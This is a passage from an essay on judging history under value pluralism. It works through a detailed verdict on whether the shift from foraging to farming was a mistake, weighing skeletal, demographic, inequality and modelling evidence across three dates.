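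Peace terms of this kind demand less, so more societies can reach them. But Rawls saw that any truce depends on a balance of power, and new technology can upset that balance. A government that tolerates a minority because it can't control it may stop doing so once it has better surveillance. Rawls also thought that people could come to support a truce's terms on principle. Catholics and Protestants in Europe first tolerated each other from exhaustion, and their descendants came to believe in toleration. A modus vivendi is therefore a sensible place to begin, especially if no group gains a decisive advantage before toleration becomes a habit.

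People with different standards could also live apart, as in Nozick's world of many communities. Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He compares a free society to a group of islands, each under its own authority, with the state as little more than an umpire. He thinks communities don't have to be liberal internally, provided that members can leave. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that the people a community treats worst are often the least able to leave, a more general form of the worry about Amish teenagers.

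Technology creates a further difficulty because its effects cross borders. Suppose a country that loses thousands of children a year to malaria wants to release mosquitoes carrying a gene drive, a genetic change designed to pass to nearly all their offspring. A neighbouring country believes that nobody should remake a wild species. The mosquitoes will cross the border even if the neighbour objects, and its citizens can't escape them by moving. But if the neighbour can veto the release, it imposes its own standards on the first country, where children will die of a disease their government was trying to end.

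Neither country can simply live by its own standards. Leibo and colleagues, who also describe how people live together without agreement, in their case as a "patchwork quilt", note that communities constantly press their norms on outsiders. Environmental groups seek laws that bind industries with other priorities, and social media companies apply one set of rules to billions of people. Separation works for buggies and telephones, whose effects are mostly local. The effects of gene drives and CFCs spread more widely, so communities need some shared authority over them, and they have to agree on how it will make decisions before they can agree on what it should decide.

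### Does pluralism make every verdict arbitrary?

Even without a common scale, we can compare some things, so a judge isn't necessarily free to choose whatever weights produce the answer they like. Gray concluded from Berlin's pluralism that we can't speak of progress or decline from one tradition to another. Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, replied that Gray had confused incommensurability with incomparability. Without a unit of artistic merit, we can still judge that two artists belong in the same league without being exactly equal, and that a third falls plainly below them both.

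People can weigh a technology's effects against each other without a common unit. No unit measures both a smoother-running engine and damage to a child's brain, but hardly anyone who understood the choice would find it close. Bernard Williams called it baseless to assume that people can weigh two considerations only by using a third that both have in common. A town that refuses to demolish its old market hall for a car park has weighed beauty against money without converting beauty into money.

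Pluralists don't have to accept a society's own verdict on itself. As Yumatle explains in *Pluralism*, they don't treat culture as the final authority, so a slaveholding society can't defend itself by saying that it ranks order above liberty.

The scores for A, B and C also show how much a judge can say without choosing weights. Anyone who accepts the scores and the list of standards has to agree that B is better than C. Between A and B, the judge can report that B is better only if wisdom and steering get more than two-thirds of the weight. Other people can check that claim and see exactly what they disagree about. A judge who reports only that "A went better" leaves out this most useful part of the result.

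Some choices will remain that reasons cannot settle. Joseph Raz thinks this is normal, because reasons often make several options acceptable without showing that one is best, and people then simply choose. Critics reply that simply choosing is fine between a banana and a pear but looks frivolous in a moral decision. It is less frivolous when the choice is made by the people who will have to live with the result. If two ways of life really are on a par, an outside judge has no grounds for overruling them.

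## A worked verdict: the change from foraging to farming

From about 12,000 years ago, people in many parts of the world gradually shifted from living mainly on wild food to depending on crops and herds. The best-known verdict on this change is Jared Diamond's *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987). Diamond blames farming for social and sexual inequality, disease and despotism, and thinks humanity has never recovered.

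To call farming a mistake is to claim both that its results were bad and that somebody chose wrongly. Assadi rejects the second claim. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, so when growing populations fought over territory, farmers tended to win. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Stone Age people had no way to decide together whether this should happen, so Assadi concludes that it was not a mistake. But he accepts that early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than foragers, so the change could still have been a disaster even if nobody chose wrongly.

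Freethought Blogs' *Agriculture was a mistake* (2016) objects that Diamond never says what would count as a mistake or what a successful species would look like. Its title adds that seven billion people would not exist without farming.

### Fixing the terms

The trajectory is the spread of farming and everything that followed from it. It lasted too long for a single date of judgement, so there are three: one for the first farmers in each region, one for the farmers of the following millennia up to about 1800, and one for people today.

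The baseline is how people in the same places would probably have lived if they had gone on foraging. Most writers instead use earlier foragers, because their bones can be studied. The threshold is whether farmers did better or worse than the baseline. The safest standpoint to start from is the values that foragers and farmers probably shared, such as having enough to eat, seeing their children survive and not being coerced.

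### Shorter and sicker?

As with the Romans, much of the evidence on health comes from adult height. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020) cites a review that found that height fell when people adopted farming in 14 analyses from several continents, though in some places it stayed level or rose. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (Wells, Pomeroy and Stock, 2021) gives the usual reasons: early farmers ate a narrower range of food, ran a greater risk of famine, and were exposed to more infections because they lived in settled communities.

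Genetic differences, rather than worse diets, may explain why Europe's first farmers were shorter than the foragers before them. Many of these farmers were migrants, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that the foragers had genes for greater height.

Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tested this on the remains of 167 prehistoric Europeans with both measurable bones and usable DNA. They predicted each person's height from the DNA and compared it with the height estimated from the bones. Relative to those predictions, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were 3.82 centimetres shorter than earlier foragers. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time.

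The result is fragile. Only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming, and only 46 lived in the Neolithic. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 centimetres, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 12% of the time. They think this adjustment overcorrects, because it partly counts the same genes twice, but they still advise caution. They also note that an earlier study of 1,159 skeletons found similar heights just before and after farming arrived in Europe.

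A more serious problem is that the 23 foragers used as the baseline lived between 38,000 and 6,400 years ago, and people may have been getting shorter long before farming began. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, measured 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions and found that body size had begun to fall before farming in most of them. If height was already falling by, say, half a centimetre every thousand years, anyone who compared hunters of 12,000 years ago with farmers of 7,000 years ago would wrongly attribute 2.5 centimetres of the decline to farming.

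Stock and colleagues also found large differences between regions. Height was fairly stable in China, where people domesticated local plants and mixed farming with foraging for a very long time. In the Levant, men's height fell until about 9,000 years ago and then levelled off. In South Asia, height declined throughout the last 10,000 years.

The evidence from teeth and skulls is also mixed. Illness or hunger in childhood can leave grooves in tooth enamel. According to *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin*, the share of people along the Nile with such defects rose from about 40% to 70% when farming began. But *3D enamel profilometry reveals faster growth but similar stress severity* reports that children at Çatalhöyük, an early farming town in what is now Turkey, showed little sign of early stress and grew much like well-nourished children today. Marciniak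 and colleagues found at least one mark of stress in 14 of 18 Neolithic skulls, but only five of their forager skulls were complete enough for the same check.

Such marks are also hard to interpret because a child has to survive an illness for some time before it leaves a trace in bone. A group with many damaged skulls may have been sicker than its neighbours, or better at keeping sick children alive. Studies of living people can help interpret the marks. Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, linked childhood lesions to signs of immune function in adults.

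Early farmers were therefore probably less healthy than foragers in many regions, but not everywhere, and part of the difference predates farming. In Europe, health eventually recovered. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe, describes a gradual recovery over 6,000 years, or about 240 generations.

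### More people

Farming's clearest success was population growth. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* puts the world's population just before farming at perhaps six million. The population is now more than eight billion.

*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes the standard theory of how this growth began. Settled mothers with plenty of starchy food had more children, and the population grew by 1% to 2% a year. Then deaths, especially of infants, caught up with births. The boom had to be short, since a population growing at 1% a year would grow about 21,000-fold in a thousand years. Researchers disagree about how widespread the boom was. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* reports that populations of early farmers in the Fertile Crescent grew no faster than those of foragers in western North America.

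The Agta of the Philippines, who combine foraging with some farming, show the same difference on a small scale. At 2014 birth rates, a settled mother who farmed more would have 7.7 children, compared with 6.6 for a mobile mother who foraged more, according to *Demography of grandmothering*. Farming may also have reduced people's free time. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* reports that Agta who spend more time farming have less leisure, and that children in farming societies generally start work younger.

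Whether a larger population is an improvement depends on how the judge adds up welfare. Suppose farming replaced six million foragers, whose lives were each worth 10 units, with 60 million people whose lives were each worth 8. Average welfare would fall by a fifth, but total welfare would rise from 60 million units to 480 million. A judge who cares about the total will call this a great success, while one who cares only how well people live, not how many there are, will call it a decline.

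### Inequality and the state

Diamond's charge that farming brought inequality looks weaker than it did in 1987, at least for wealth and for the early period. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) compared house sizes within settlements in nine regions, for 2,000 years before and after crops became common. It used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all houses are the same size and approaches 1 when one household has nearly all the space. It found no robust sign of a rise in inequality in any region. In some regions, such as the Andes, this may only be because few houses survive.

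In the Carpathian Basin, around modern Hungary, inequality stayed low for much longer. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* (Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 110 sites. The Gini coefficient for houses averaged 0.21, with no significant difference between the earlier and later periods. Duffy and colleagues think people kept inequality down by burying valuables with the dead, putting spare labour into shared works such as ditches, and leaving when a village became too unequal. They also cite a larger dataset in which inequality across Eurasia began to rise about 2,500 years after farming started.

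House sizes are no test of the charge of sexual inequality, because husbands and wives usually lived in the same house. Bones from the central Mediterranean offer a hint. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) reports that women's height there recovered later than men's after its low point. That might mean families fed daughters worse than sons, but boys' growth also responds more strongly to changes in diet.

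In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott offers an explanation for the long delay. People in Mesopotamia grew crops and lived in villages for thousands of years before there were states, so he blames rulers more than farming for the drudgery, taxes and slavery that came later. But he thinks grain made rulers possible. Wheat and barley ripen above ground at a predictable time and are easy to measure, store and carry away, so a tax collector can arrive at harvest and take a share. Cassava is harder to tax because a family can leave it in the ground until the collector has gone.

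The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali (2022) found support for this in worldwide data, where complex hierarchies are associated with cereals rather than with fertile land as such. The archaeologist Patrick Kirch, however, argues that full states arose in Hawaii on taro and sweet potatoes, which is a difficulty for Scott. David Graeber and David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), describe very large settlements in prehistoric Ukraine whose people grew grain but left no clear trace of kings. Specialists also disagree about how many of the labourers listed on the earliest Mesopotamian tablets were slaves. Scott's account of why grain suited tax collectors is persuasive, but it is less persuasive as a general rule that states need grain or that growing it leads to them.

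Nobody has good evidence on whether farming made people more violent. Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?* expresses doubt that foragers committed less murder, rape and kidnapping, but it gives no figures. At Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, a foragers' cemetery more than 13,000 years old, about two-thirds of 61 skeletons have injuries, many from weapons. Among more than 2,300 early farmers from north-western Europe, more than one in ten had weapon injuries. The gap is weak evidence about foragers in general, because the forager figure comes from a single cemetery and the farmer figure from around 180 sites.

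### How foragers lost their land

Assadi's account depends on farmers displacing foragers. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, modelled how this might have happened, using equations that ecologists developed for competing species. If H is the number of foragers and F the number of farmers, then in simplified notation:

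Yearly change in H = g₁H(1 − H/K₁) − d₁HF

Yearly change in F = g₂F(1 − F/K₂) + a·d₁HF − d₂HF

Here g₁ and g₂ are the growth rates of foragers and farmers, K₁ and K₂ are the largest number of each that the land can feed, and d₁ and d₂ measure the losses each group suffers from contact with the other. The farmers' growth includes new arrivals from elsewhere. The foragers' losses include people who die, people who move away and the share, *a*, who become farmers.

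Once farmers have filled the land, a few remaining foragers can recover only if g₁ is greater than d₁K₂. Better crops raise K₂ and make that harder, so foragers can vanish even if no farmer wants them gone.

Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues fitted the model to radiocarbon dates from three regions where farmers arrived as migrants. In the fitted model, foragers took an average of 341 years to disappear in eastern Spain, 523 on the Japanese island of Kyushu and 735 in Denmark. For Denmark, more than half of the accepted versions of the model still had foragers at the end of the period studied. The estimates rely on only 69, 58 and 102 dates, and the researchers considered only cases in which farmers eventually replaced foragers. The results therefore show that population growth and contact could explain the replacement, but not that it was inevitable.

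Competition with farmers doesn't explain everything, either. Parkinson and colleagues report that farmers seem to have settled parts of Italy where no foragers were living. Competition also can't explain why the first farmers began farming.

### The four structural standards

**Stability.** Early farming populations in Europe were less stable than the forager populations before them. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* reports growth after farming arrived, followed by a collapse. Parkinson and colleagues used 5,263 radiocarbon dates to roughly estimate the population of the central Mediterranean, and found that it peaked about 600 years after farming arrived, then declined for about a thousand years. Farming survived these crashes. Today, eight billion people spread over every continent are much harder for a drought or a volcano to wipe out than six million foragers were, but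 farming societies have also invented nuclear weapons. Nobody can estimate with confidence whether the risk of catastrophe is now lower than it was for foragers.

**Coherence.** Villages in the Carpathian Basin seem to have managed their disputes fairly well for a long time. Some covered up to 100 hectares by about 5000 to 4500 BC, before people dispersed into smaller ones. People could end a quarrel by leaving if they had somewhere to go, but this became harder as land filled up, and Scott suggests that the walls of early states kept subjects in as well as raiders out. This verdict is tentative because evidence such as a ditch shows that people worked together, but not that everyone had a say.

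**Wisdom.** The first farmers could not have known what farming would lead to. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* notes that people usually took thousands of years to domesticate crops and to come to depend on them. A family that sowed a little more grain than its grandparents had was probably making a sensible decision. The first farmers do worst on reversibility, though through no fault of their own. If farming feeds ten times as many people as foraging and the population grows to match, a return to foraging would starve nine people in ten.

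**Steering.** Nobody directed the change as a whole, and even in Spain, where replacement took 341 years, no one lived to see more than a fraction of it. People did have some local control. On Kyushu and elsewhere in Japan, the spread of farming slowed and sometimes reversed. In northern Europe, farming stopped advancing around 5200 BC for more than a thousand years, although foragers in Denmark had contact with farmers to the south. The foragers may have preferred their own way of life, but crops from the Near East also grew poorly that far north. Migrants eventually brought farming to Denmark.

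### The completed table

Each entry compares farming societies with continued foraging, and the words in brackets show how sure the finding is.

| Standard | First farmers | Farmers up to about 1800 | People today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Worse in many regions (moderate) | Mixed (low) | Far better (high) |
| Equality of wealth | Little change (moderate) | Worse, especially under states (moderate) | Worse (high) |
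| Safety from violence | Unknown | Unknown | Probably better in most countries (moderate) |
| Stability | Worse in parts of Europe (moderate) | Farming lasted, but many communities did not (moderate) | Fewer natural dangers, more man-made ones (no overall finding) |
| Coherence | Adequate where studied (low) | Often poor under early states (low) | Varies by country |
| Wisdom | No clear fault (moderate) | Varies by ruler and period | Depends on present decisions |
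| Steering | Local only (high) | Local or national only (high) | Better, but still partial (moderate) |

The most secure judgment about outcomes is that health is better today than among foragers. Foragers' life expectancy at birth averages about 30 years, according to *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*. The worldwide figure is now about 73. The low figure for foragers mostly reflects deaths in childhood, and many who grew up reached old age. But parents in almost any society would consider fewer child deaths an improvement.

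### Which verdicts survive

The finding that people today are healthier than foragers holds from most standpoints. It also holds if the baseline changes, unless the judge thinks foragers would have developed vaccines and hospitals without farming. The finding that nobody steered the whole process is also secure, but whether that counts against the change to farming depends on how much the judge values self-government.

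The finding on early farmers' health depends more on the baseline. It is strongest when they are compared with much earlier hunters, and weaker when they are compared with foragers whose height was already falling. As far as we can tell from their houses, farming did not make the first farmers unequal. The claim that it made people unequal becomes plausible only after many centuries.

The overall verdict on farming depends on how much weight each standard gets, because neither farming nor foraging is better on every standard at any date. A judge who cares most about health will condemn farming as of 5000 BC and praise it as of today, while one who cares most about equality may do the reverse.

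The judge must also decide how much weight to give each date. The Population Reference Bureau estimates, with a good deal of guesswork, that about 117 billion people have ever been born. Roughly 90 billion were born between 8000 BC and 1850, most of them in farming societies without modern medicine, and about 15 billion have been born since. If every life counts equally, the middle column of the table should get about six times the weight of the last, though its findings on health are the least certain.

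People who defend farming usually point to the last column. Diamond anticipated them by asking who today would change places with a medieval peasant or a caveman. Hardly anyone would, but asking only people today lets farming's distant beneficiaries judge it for everybody, including children who died in Neolithic villages long before antibiotics. A judge can still think the whole process was worth it, but should say openly that it harmed some people and that others, thousands of years later, got most of the benefits.

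People today may not be beneficiaries of farming in the ordinary sense. If foraging had continued, different people would have met and had different children, and nobody now alive would have been born. Farming therefore can't have made today's people better off than they would otherwise have been, a difficulty Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Freethought Blogs is right that billions of people owe their lives to farming, but that counts in farming's favour only if creating a good life is itself a benefit.

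The evidence also comes mainly from the farmers' side, because their descendants wrote the histories. *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* notes that forager populations have been dying out since the Neolithic. Many of the remaining foragers live in deserts, forests and mountains that farmers did not want, so they may be a poor guide to life in the fertile valleys that foragers lost, where food was probably easier to find. Few people today miss foraging, but hardly any of them have tried it, so this is weak evidence in farming's favour.

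Assadi is right that the first farmers don't deserve blame for the results of farming. They could not have foreseen those results, and no village could have stopped farming from spreading by giving it up. Diamond's "worst mistake" is therefore a poor description even of the centuries in which farming left people sicker. It is fairer to blame people for particular decisions when they had alternatives, such as a king's decision to take grain from hungry villages when he could have taken less.
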